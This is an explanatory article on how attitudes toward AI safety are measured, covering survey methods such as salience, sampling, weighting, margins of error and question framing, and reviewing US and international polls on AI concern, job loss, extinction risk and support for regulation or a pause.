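# Public, academic and commercial attitudes toward AI safety, and what changes them

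## What counts as an attitude toward AI safety, and how it is measured

AI safety is the work and rules meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or escape from human control. People disagree about how much of it the world needs. Some think AI could end human life, others think that fear distracts from harms already happening, and many have no settled view. Pollsters and academics measure these attitudes, and campaigners on several sides try to change them.

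*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) sorts earlier surveys into those of the general public, AI experts, and elites such as chief executives and policymakers. The public matters because voters can pressure governments, and legislators learn what worries voters partly from polls, as Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) note in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*. AI researchers set their profession's norms, such as which risks researchers can raise at a conference and still be taken seriously, and which tests reviewers expect. Companies decide what gets built, especially frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. Nobody can poll a company like a person, so the evidence about companies comes from executives' statements, staff surveys, budgets and conduct.

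Open letters have been a large part of the public argument about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), announced that January in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), called for research on making AI do what people want. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and thousands of others signed it. It mentions "potential pitfalls" but never extinction. The tone had changed by 22 March 2023, when the institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the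 risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. TechTarget reported that critics wanted society to deal with the existing problem of AI bias instead. Most Americans agreed with the statement when polled, and prominent people issued new warnings in September 2026.

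### The harms people are asked about

"Risk from AI" covers several different things, and a respondent who hears the phrase may have any of them in mind.

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey, includes the everyday case of AI-generated calls or messages that manipulate people into giving up credit card or social security numbers. An accident is unintended harm from a system that fails or is deployed carelessly, such as a medical AI that recommends the wrong cancer treatment. Job loss fits the list less neatly because it can happen when the technology works as its makers hoped, but pollsters often ask about it and many people think of it first.

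Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Extinction could result from loss of control, but also from people misusing AI to make a weapon. Someone can therefore expect some form of loss of control and still think extinction far-fetched. Existential risk is a wider term that covers extinction and any similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

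Careful questionnaires treat these harms separately. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for instance, has one group of questions about loss of human control and another about the replacement of workers. But people who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about others too. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, the concern items are combined into one scale with an alpha of 0.87 (alpha measures how consistently a set of answers moves together, with 1 as the maximum).

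### Five things a headline figure can blur

A headline such as "most people fear AI" could rest on at least five different measurements.

Belief is how likely a person thinks harm is, and concern is how worried they say they are. Somebody who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% may be very worried about it, while somebody who is sure that AI will destroy jobs may not be worried. People can also have good and bad feelings about AI at the same time. In a 2025 Ipsos poll in 30 countries, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 52% said AI products made them nervous and 59% said the products had more benefits than drawbacks. Those figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% must have said both.

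Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. Researchers usually measure it by what people raise unprompted. Gallup (2026), for example, asks without listing options, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objects that this question mixes how important an issue is to someone with how much of a problem it currently is, meaning how far things are from what the person wants. In Wlezien's model, people name the issue with the largest product of the two. Suppose a voter gives the economy an importance of 0.5 and AI 0.2, and rates the size of the problem at 2 for the economy and 4 for AI. The products are 1.0 and 0.8, so she names the economy. If the economy then improves until its problem score is 1, its product drops to 0.5 and she names AI, although her view of AI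 has not changed. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that asking for the most important *issue* instead produced strikingly similar answers, and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive."

Support for a policy is a separate attitude from perceived risk. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has respondents rate on one seven-point scale whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, and on another whether it requires regulation. A person may reasonably believe AI is risky but oppose a law because she doesn't trust the government to write it. For this reason, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats trust in institutions, alongside perceived risk, as a possible predictor of support for slowing AI down.

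Last comes action: voting on the issue, donating, changing jobs or, for a company, spending money on safety.

Ruth, a hypothetical survey respondent, is a bookkeeper in Ohio. She tells a pollster that there is a one in five chance of AI causing a catastrophe in her lifetime and that she is very worried. She names AI when an open-ended question asks for the country's most important problem, and she strongly supports compulsory safety tests for new models. These answers put her near the top of the scale on belief, concern, salience and policy support. In November, both candidates for her seat in Congress promise the same testing bill, so she chooses between them on taxes. She has never given money to a cause, nobody has asked her to, and her job has nothing to do with AI. She takes no action on AI safety, and this is consistent with the attitudes she reported.

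In the standard model of voting that Wlezien describes, a voter marks a candidate down on each issue by the distance between the candidate's position and her own, multiplied by the weight she gives that issue. If two candidates hold the same position on AI, the issue lowers both their scores equally, so it does not affect her choice between them, however much weight she gives it.

Even when candidates do differ, stated importance may be a poor guide to behaviour. Good Authority's *What is issue importance* describes the usual expectation that people think more about the issues they call personally important, look for more information on them and are potentially more likely to vote based on them. Niemi and Bartels tested the claim about voting in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, using American election-study questions from 1979 and 1980, and found no sign that people gave more weight to the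 issues they had rated as important. Those questions are old and concern other subjects, but the result is still a reason not to predict votes from how worried people say they are about AI.

### Samples, weights and margins

In a probability sample, pollsters pick people at random from the population, so nearly everyone could be chosen. They rely on this randomness to draw conclusions about millions of people from a survey of a thousand. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, who typically sign up online for a reward.

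Even good probability samples lose most of the people they start with. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives the figures for a survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation, recruits its panel by post from randomly chosen home addresses. The recruitment surveys had a 12% response rate. Of the respondents Pew invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those were still active by June. Of the panellists sampled that month, 86% took part. Multiplied together, these rates leave about 3% of the original sample. People with strong feelings about AI are unlikely to have selected themselves in, because nearly all of the loss came before anyone could have known what the June questions would be.

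Weighting corrects the remaining imbalances that the pollster knows about. Suppose graduates make up half of the respondents but only a third of adults. The pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a third, so the sample matches the population on education. Pew weights by age, race, party, religion, 2024 vote and several other traits. It can't weight by fear of AI, because no census records how common that fear is.

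The margin of error is how far a poll's result may differ from the true value by chance. By convention, it is set so that 95 out of 100 repetitions of the poll would fall within that distance of the true value. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen respondents, it is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and a result of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way.

Weighting makes the margin larger, because the poll leans harder on some respondents than on others. Statisticians call the increase in variability the design effect. A design effect of 1.5 multiplies the margin by √1.5, about 1.22, which turns 3.1 points into 3.8. The poll is then as precise as an unweighted one of 667 people. (Pew's June survey had a margin of 1.8 points where the plain formula gives 1.66, so its design effect was about 1.2.)

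A poll's margin of error grows quickly when the results are broken down by subgroup. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* gives a margin of 8 points for a subgroup of 160. The margin is also larger for changes between polls. If two polls each have a margin of 3.8 points, the change between them has a margin of 5.4, so a rise in worry about AI from 50% to 54% could be noise.

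These calculations don't account for people who answer in bad faith, and opt-in samples attract them. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, 6% said they used a made-up social media platform, and 18% fell for at least one of four traps. Such respondents tend to say yes to everything, which inflates the figures for rare views. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the identical question to its own panel, it got 3%. Screening helps only somewhat, since removing everyone who fell for a trap nearly eliminated the yes-to-everything pattern in Mercer's data, but keeping only people matched to voter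 records made it worse.

Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's methods chief, says in its *Q&A* of May 2026 that opt-in polls may match probability polls on what all adults think about a given topic, but that their errors concentrate among young adults and in rare behaviours. An opt-in figure for how many adults worry about AI may therefore be usable, but one for how many under-30s would leave a job over AI deserves very little trust.

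### Wording, and what an experiment adds

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question or message rather than its substance. Yeager and colleagues produced a large one in 2009. They randomly assigned each person in a probability sample of 906 Americans one of four versions of the "most important problem" question. When the question was the traditional one, about the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment. The share was 7% when the question was about the world today and 14% when it was about the world in the future. It reached 25%, more than for any other problem, when the question was about the most serious problem the world would face "if nothing is done to stop it." Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% with the traditional version to 10% with the last.

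The four questions differ in content, so the 25% result is no more accurate than the 1% result. But the gravest harms that people fear from AI are also worldwide and mostly in the future, so a low score on the traditional question is weak evidence that people don't care about those harms.

Question format can also affect answers, because people who are unsure or have no opinion tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias. It could affect the agree-or-disagree item in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* on whether AI "requires regulation", but is less likely to affect the same questionnaire's choice between opportunity and risk, which offers no statement to agree with.

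Yeager and colleagues could attribute the jump from 1% to 25% to wording because each respondent got a question at random. The groups therefore differed beforehand only by chance, which a margin of error accounts for. Without random assignment, a correlation in a survey can have several explanations. If people who think AI is dangerous also favour regulation, the belief may have produced the support. But distrust of technology companies could have produced both, or people who already wanted regulation could be exaggerating the danger. To test whether the belief affects support, a researcher shows a warning about AI to a random half of the respondents and something unrelated to the rest. The difference between the two halves' answers afterwards is the treatment effect.

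Experiments need more people than polls do. If 1,000 respondents are split into halves and answers are near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is 6.2 points, so a message that moves opinion by 3 points would usually go undetected. Getting the margin down to 3 points requires more than 2,000 people in each group. But an experiment's sample doesn't need to match the population as closely as a poll's does. In Yeager and colleagues' test, the share naming global warming or the environment went from 2% to 21% in a random telephone sample, and from 1% to 21% when they repeated the test on an opt-in panel.

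Random assignment does not remove the demand effect, a change in answers because respondents guess what the researchers want to hear. Only the people who read the warning get the hint, so the change can look like persuasion. An answer given two minutes after reading a message is also weak evidence of what someone will think over the following month, unless the researchers ask again. To show that anyone like Ruth would behave differently, researchers have to count donations, letters to representatives or votes, not just record opinions.

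## Polls on whether AI will help or harm

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the full series, which ends with the June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults.

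| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern has risen 15 points since 2021, but 14 of those points came between December 2022 and August 2023. Readings since then differ by so little that chance could explain the differences. A change of wording doesn't explain the jump, because Pew had already dropped its 2021 wording by December 2022, when concern was still at 38%. The 2021 version asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a definition, according to a footnote in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

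The cause of the jump is less clear. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks before the December survey, and the pause letter and the extinction statement both came out before the next one, so this series can't show whether people were reacting to the product, the warnings or the news coverage of both.

The total has been flat since 2023 only because some groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, the first majority in that age group. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. These changes are too large to be noise, even with the wider margins of error for single age groups.

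Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, who used to be the more worried party. Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while Republican concern fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

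Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples, and found more negative than positive views in every one. The size of the gap depends a lot on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. Pew and Gallup both offer one, and in both surveys only 9% of people gave the positive answer. In a Quinnipiac telephone poll of 1,397 adults, by contrast, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% more harm than good, leaving 11% for all other responses. The negative share is close to Pew's 52%, but the positive share is nearly four times as high. Perhaps many of the people who answer "equally" in Pew's survey would lean positive if they had to choose, although the two questions also differ in other ways. The finding that about half of Americans are worried is therefore robust, but the ratio of more than five worried Americans to each excited one is partly a product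 of the answer options.

Pew's concern question measures how people feel now. For a forecast, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 how AI would affect society over the next 20 years. Sixteen percent said positively, 40% negatively, and 31% equally positively and negatively, while 13% were not sure. Half of the negative group chose "very negative", and 4% of all respondents chose "very positive". People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect on themselves and 31% a negative one. Sixty-three percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In an AP-NORC poll that October, 64% said "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

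### Confidence in government and companies

In the February survey, 67% of Americans had "not too much" confidence or none in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with no confidence at all rose from 21% to 26%, which accounts for the whole increase. Gottfried and colleagues also found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as two years earlier.

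Confidence in government changed little overall because large shifts in the two parties partly offset each other. The share of Republicans who lack confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. The White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which seems to explain these shifts better than anything that happened in AI. If so, much of what this question measures is trust in whoever governs. The parties did not differ meaningfully in their confidence in companies in 2024, but now 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence in them.

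The share of Americans who say they trust their government to regulate AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Pew asked Americans in spring 2025 whether they trusted or distrusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 44% said they trusted it. At about the same time, Ipsos found that only 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country it surveyed. Stanford HAI reports both figures. In the February 2026 survey, which used a five-step scale, 25% had at least "some" confidence and only 5% had more than that.

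### Does familiarity breed acceptance?

National figures don't fit the theory that people fear AI because it is unfamiliar and will worry less as they use it. The share of adults who used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in February 2026, and the share using any chatbot rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49%, but concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. Gottfried and colleagues changed the question in 2026 from "have you ever used" to "do you ever use", which probably makes the growth look smaller than it was, because people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could say yes only to the old version.

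This doesn't sink the theory, since users might have relaxed while non-users grew more worried. The breakdowns by group offer a better test.

| Group (February 2026) | Use chatbots | Expect a positive effect on society | Expect a negative effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 17% | 39% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 18% | 38% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% |
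| Men | 50% | 22% | 36% |
| Women | 47% | 11% | 43% |
| Asian adults | 70% | 30% | 24% |
| White adults | 46% | 15% | 43% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% |
| Republicans | 49% | 19% | 37% |
| Democrats | 50% | 14% | 43% |

Income fits the theory, because richer Americans use chatbots more and are more hopeful. So do the figures for Asian adults, whose greater optimism persisted when Gottfried and colleagues accounted for gender, age, income and education. Age doesn't fit, because the youngest adults are among the heaviest users but the most pessimistic. Older people aren't much more positive, but 21% of those over 65 aren't sure. Men and women are almost equally likely to use chatbots, yet men are twice as likely to expect a good outcome. More men than women use them daily, 27% against 20%, but such a small gap could hardly explain the difference in outlook.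 Democrats and Republicans use chatbots at the same rate but differ in outlook.

Education also counts against the theory, at least on jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, half of college graduates used AI tools regularly, and graduates were also the most worried about losing jobs to AI (da Costa, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*).

Pew's closest measure of familiarity with AI is how much people have heard about it. Of those who had heard a lot, 20% expected a positive effect on society, 39% expected a negative one, and 8% weren't sure. Of those who had heard a little, the figures were 13%, 41% and 16%. Hearing more about AI therefore seems to go with more optimism and less uncertainty, but almost as much pessimism.

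That makes sense if people separate their own experience from their view of society. Among chatbot users, 61% said the tools helped their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. But saving an hour a week with a chatbot tells a bookkeeper little about whether her daughter will lose a job to AI.

None of these comparisons can show whether using AI makes people optimistic about it, because people who already like AI are more likely to start using it. To find out, researchers would have to give chatbots to a random half of a group of non-users and survey everyone some months later.

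People can expect AI to destroy jobs without being more concerned than excited about it. Pew Research Center found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s expecting AI to mean fewer US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73%, while the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. Fear for jobs may explain young people's growing concern. But among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting job losses also rose, from 69% to 72%, while the share more concerned than excited fell by 9 points. They may expect to retire before the losses affect them.

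### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that in Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, a share matched only in Italy. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India. Pew surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that concern was growing in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries.

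Five days after Pew published those results, Gallup published a 37-country survey with much more positive headline results. In 34 of the countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. Pew's series is about AI spreading through daily life, which may worry even people who feel positive about AI in general. Like Pew, Gallup found high levels of worry in Western countries, according to Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*.

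Ipsos measures excitement and nervousness separately. It reads out statements such as "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" and counts who agrees. The 2026 results by region, from Ipsos (2026), show how differently the two feelings are distributed:

| Region | Excited | Nervous | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% | +12 |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% | +9 |
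| Europe | 39% | 50% | −11 |
| North America | 29% | 65% | −36 |

Europeans are much less excited about AI than people in the Asia-Pacific region, but no more nervous. North Americans are unusually nervous and unexcited.

Agree-or-disagree questions like these are prone to acquiescence bias, and this tendency to agree may be stronger in some countries than in others. The Asia-Pacific figures add up to 116% and the European ones to 89%, which is consistent with such a difference. Subtracting one figure from the other removes most of the effect, because a tendency to agree inflates both. The regions still differ by up to 48 points after this, so answering habits can't be the main reason for the gap.

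British attitudes toward AI are similar to those in North America. In 2026, 62% of Britons were nervous about AI products and 29% were excited, down 8 points within a year. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38%, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

Opinion of AI in the European Union had been improving. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who said AI brings more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, according to Ipsos data reported by Stanford HAI. That rise may have stopped, since the share fell between 2025 and 2026 in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years.

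China is among the most enthusiastic countries in the Ipsos data. Malay Mail (2026) reported that 70% of Malaysians saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI in 2026, and that the share in China was higher. In 2025, 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to reduce the time it takes them to get things done, compared with 56% across all countries surveyed. The results for India are mixed. Few Indians were more concerned than excited in Pew's 2025 survey, but Ipsos found that nervousness rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country, while excitement rose by only 2.

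These comparisons also give no clear support to the theory that familiarity breeds acceptance. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". A survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG suggests the opposite. More than 80% of respondents in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, and trust in AI was similarly high there. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it at work and between 40% and 48% trusted it. Stanford HAI notes that in population-wide data, by contrast, richer countries use AI more. Whether people view AI more favorably in countries where it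 is more widely used therefore depends on whether one measures employees' reported use or use across the whole population.

### Why rich English-speaking countries worry more

Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* finds that richer countries are consistently more pessimistic about AI, and that other English-speaking countries are nearly as pessimistic as the United States. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* likewise finds that people in the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain are more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere. But wealth and language can't fully explain these attitudes. Singapore is rich and has English as an official language, but its people are more excited than nervous. South Korea, which is also rich, had the lowest concern in Pew's 2025 survey.

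Trust in institutions could explain Singapore's optimism about AI, but it fits South Korea and Japan less well. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and trust was nearly as high in the other optimistic countries of Southeast Asia. The figure was 31% in the United States, 39% in Great Britain, 40% in Canada and 46% in Australia, all below the average of 54%. Changes in American opinion by party are also consistent with this explanation. As Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, they grew more worried about AI, while Republicans gained confidence and grew less worried. But South Koreans trusted their government no more than Australians did, and only 32% of Japanese people trusted theirs, although neither population is especially frightened of AI.

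An explanation based on expected economic gain fits Japan and South Korea better. Over 60% of people in both countries expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, as did similar shares in Nigeria, Mexico, India and the United Arab Emirates. In the United States and Canada, 67% and 68% expected AI to eliminate jobs. Americans were also the most likely of the 32 nationalities in the 2026 Ipsos survey to think AI would make their country's economy worse. Britons may have noticed fewer benefits so far, since 35% said AI had profoundly changed their daily lives, against an average of 54%. This explanation has a weakness, because expecting job losses is close to being worried about AI, and general pessimism about technology or the future could produce both answers.

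Some of the contrast may come from who takes the surveys. Online panels in poorer countries tend to have too many young, urban and educated members, and Nigerian respondents in the Melbourne study were disproportionately urban and highly educated. If such people are more hopeful about AI than their compatriots, as well-off Americans are, the surveys overstate optimism in those countries. Differences between countries remained after the Melbourne researchers controlled for age and education, but those controls wouldn't remove all the bias, since a Nigerian graduate who answers online surveys may be unlike other Nigerian graduates. Still, sampling can't explain the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea, where nearly everyone is online.

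A country where many people have heard nothing about AI could also score low on concern without being optimistic. Half of the Americans who had heard nothing about AI said they weren't sure how it would affect society, and only a quarter expected harm. That group had 127 people, so the margin of error is 10 points.

Expected economic gain fits the hard-to-explain cases best, and low trust probably adds to the worry in the United States, Britain and Canada. This judgement is based on a few dozen national averages, and countries differ in many ways besides trust and job expectations.

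Nationality is a poor guide to what an individual thinks about AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used a 2024 survey from 29 countries on job losses, driverless cars and operations by robots. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. National averages can still differ widely. In the two countries at the extremes of Pew's 2025 ranking, 50% and 16% of people are worried. If these countries were of equal size, the overall share would be 33%, and the total variance would be 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.22. Each country's average would lie 0.17 from the overall one, so the variance between countries would be 0.17², or about 0.03. Nationality would therefore account for only about 13% of the variation.

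### Which harms people name

Jobs come up in nearly every survey. Seventy-one percent of Americans told Pew in June 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs, and 5% said it would lead to more. The American figure was the third most pessimistic in Pew's 37-country survey, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). In the 29 countries Bautista and colleagues studied, about six in ten people worried that AI would take over many jobs now done by humans.

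Privacy is just as widespread a worry in the United States, where 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Pew asked about each harm separately, so the results don't show whether people worry about both equally.

Misinformation ranks high among people's concerns in surveys that ask about it by name. In the Melbourne study, 64% worried that AI content and bots were manipulating elections. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 79% of people are concerned about negative outcomes, including loss of human interaction, cybersecurity risks, loss of privacy, misinformation, deskilling and job loss. That list has no separate item for children. Parents who fear for their children's safety or schooling would have to express it through another item, so children may rank low in a survey like this only because of the choice of items.

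Open-ended questions avoid this problem but are rarer. Public First, a polling firm, found in 2026 that job displacement, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears across the countries it surveyed. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control", according to GZERO Media (2026). People therefore worry about loss of control even when pollsters don't suggest it.

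When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what type of AI first comes to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Another 4% gave a negative view of AI instead of a type, and 1% mentioned work or jobs. Because the question asked for a kind of technology, the answers are weak evidence of how much people fear any of these. They do suggest what respondents have in mind when a pollster asks how they feel about "AI", which for many of them is ChatGPT.

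Opinions vary more when the question names a use. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI for healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims, and they largely wanted a human to check its work. About half thought AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, although three in ten thought it could improve access to care. In the 29-country data, 57% would be uncomfortable in a driverless car and about half with a robot performing an operation. Filipinos were the most worried on all three subjects in that survey, even though several of their Southeast Asian neighbours top the Ipsos rankings for optimism.

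## Polls on extinction, human control and regulation

Three American polls from September 2026, a month of prominent warnings about AI, covered its most serious risks or the pace of its development. In all three, majorities were worried or thought AI was moving too fast. The polls differ on how strong a response people want, mostly because the pollsters offered different answer choices.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The 38% is a better guide to how many people are alarmed, because someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand can still be somewhat concerned.

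Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Twelve percent gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. People who fear both had to pick one, so more than 33% may fear autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

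In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of respondents said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Pollsters add clauses like that to make respondents consider a drawback. This one may not have worked, because 77% of the same respondents wanted development slowed or stopped and would see a slowdown as a benefit.

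That 77% combines two answers to a question with four options. Thirty percent said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The AP-NORC poll, published in October, covered the current pace of AI development but not what should be done about it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 people from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

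Other pollsters have offered only two answers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which voters chose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers an Axios Harris poll with a similar choice for businesses. An older Public First poll made people choose between keeping the United States at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if that meant countries like China taking the lead.

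| Poll | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast / about right / too slow | 64% / 27% / 8% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Too quickly / about right / too slowly / not sure | 63% / 19% / 2% / 16% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated / slow down / two other options | 30% / 47% / 23% including no opinion |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful / rapid, to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% / about 20% |
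| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get it right, even if slower / advance rapidly | 77% / 23% |
| Public First | Stay at the frontier / develop responsibly, even if China leads | 43% / 35% |

The majority who say AI is moving too fast looks solid. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a poll that offered a "not sure" option, which 16% of people chose. The share answering "too quickly" was only one point lower than in the AP-NORC poll seven months later, while the combined share for the two more relaxed answers was 14 points lower. People without a firm view may tend to call the pace about right when they can't say they are unsure. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found an even larger majority, 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

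Support for caution is weaker when a poll mentions a downside. Fox and Public First both mentioned China, but Fox presented staying ahead as a reason to go fast, whereas Public First presented losing the lead as a consequence of going carefully. About 80% supported the careful option in the Fox poll, compared with 35% in the Public First poll. The polls also differ in date and in how they describe caution, so the mention of a downside may not explain the whole gap. But a politician who reads only the Fox result would probably overestimate how much voters would give up for safety.

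### Why support for a halt ranges from 21% to 63%

In one survey, support for a ban on more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans on AI regulation, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of either-or choices. One option was a ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones until research proved them safe. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, which 17% chose. When the alternative was compulsory guardrails, such as measures to stop AI from evading human control, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the guardrails.

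The same voters answered both questions, and the ban was described in almost the same words each time. So at least 42% of all respondents (63 minus 21), or two-thirds of the ban's apparent supporters, picked the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. Most of those supporters evidently wanted some restriction and took the only one available. The institute also reads the result as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition."

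Answers to its questions on data centres followed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Fifty-seven percent would ban a local data centre rather than allow one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would ban one rather than allow it with guardrails.

Quinnipiac's 30% for stopping is close to the lower of the two AI Policy Institute figures, as one would expect from a question that also let people choose to slow down. The high figures come from questions without that option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, found just under two-thirds of 2,000 American adults in favour of an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Nearly three-quarters of the same sample supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares total well over 100%, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both policies. The figures don't show which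 of the two these people would choose.

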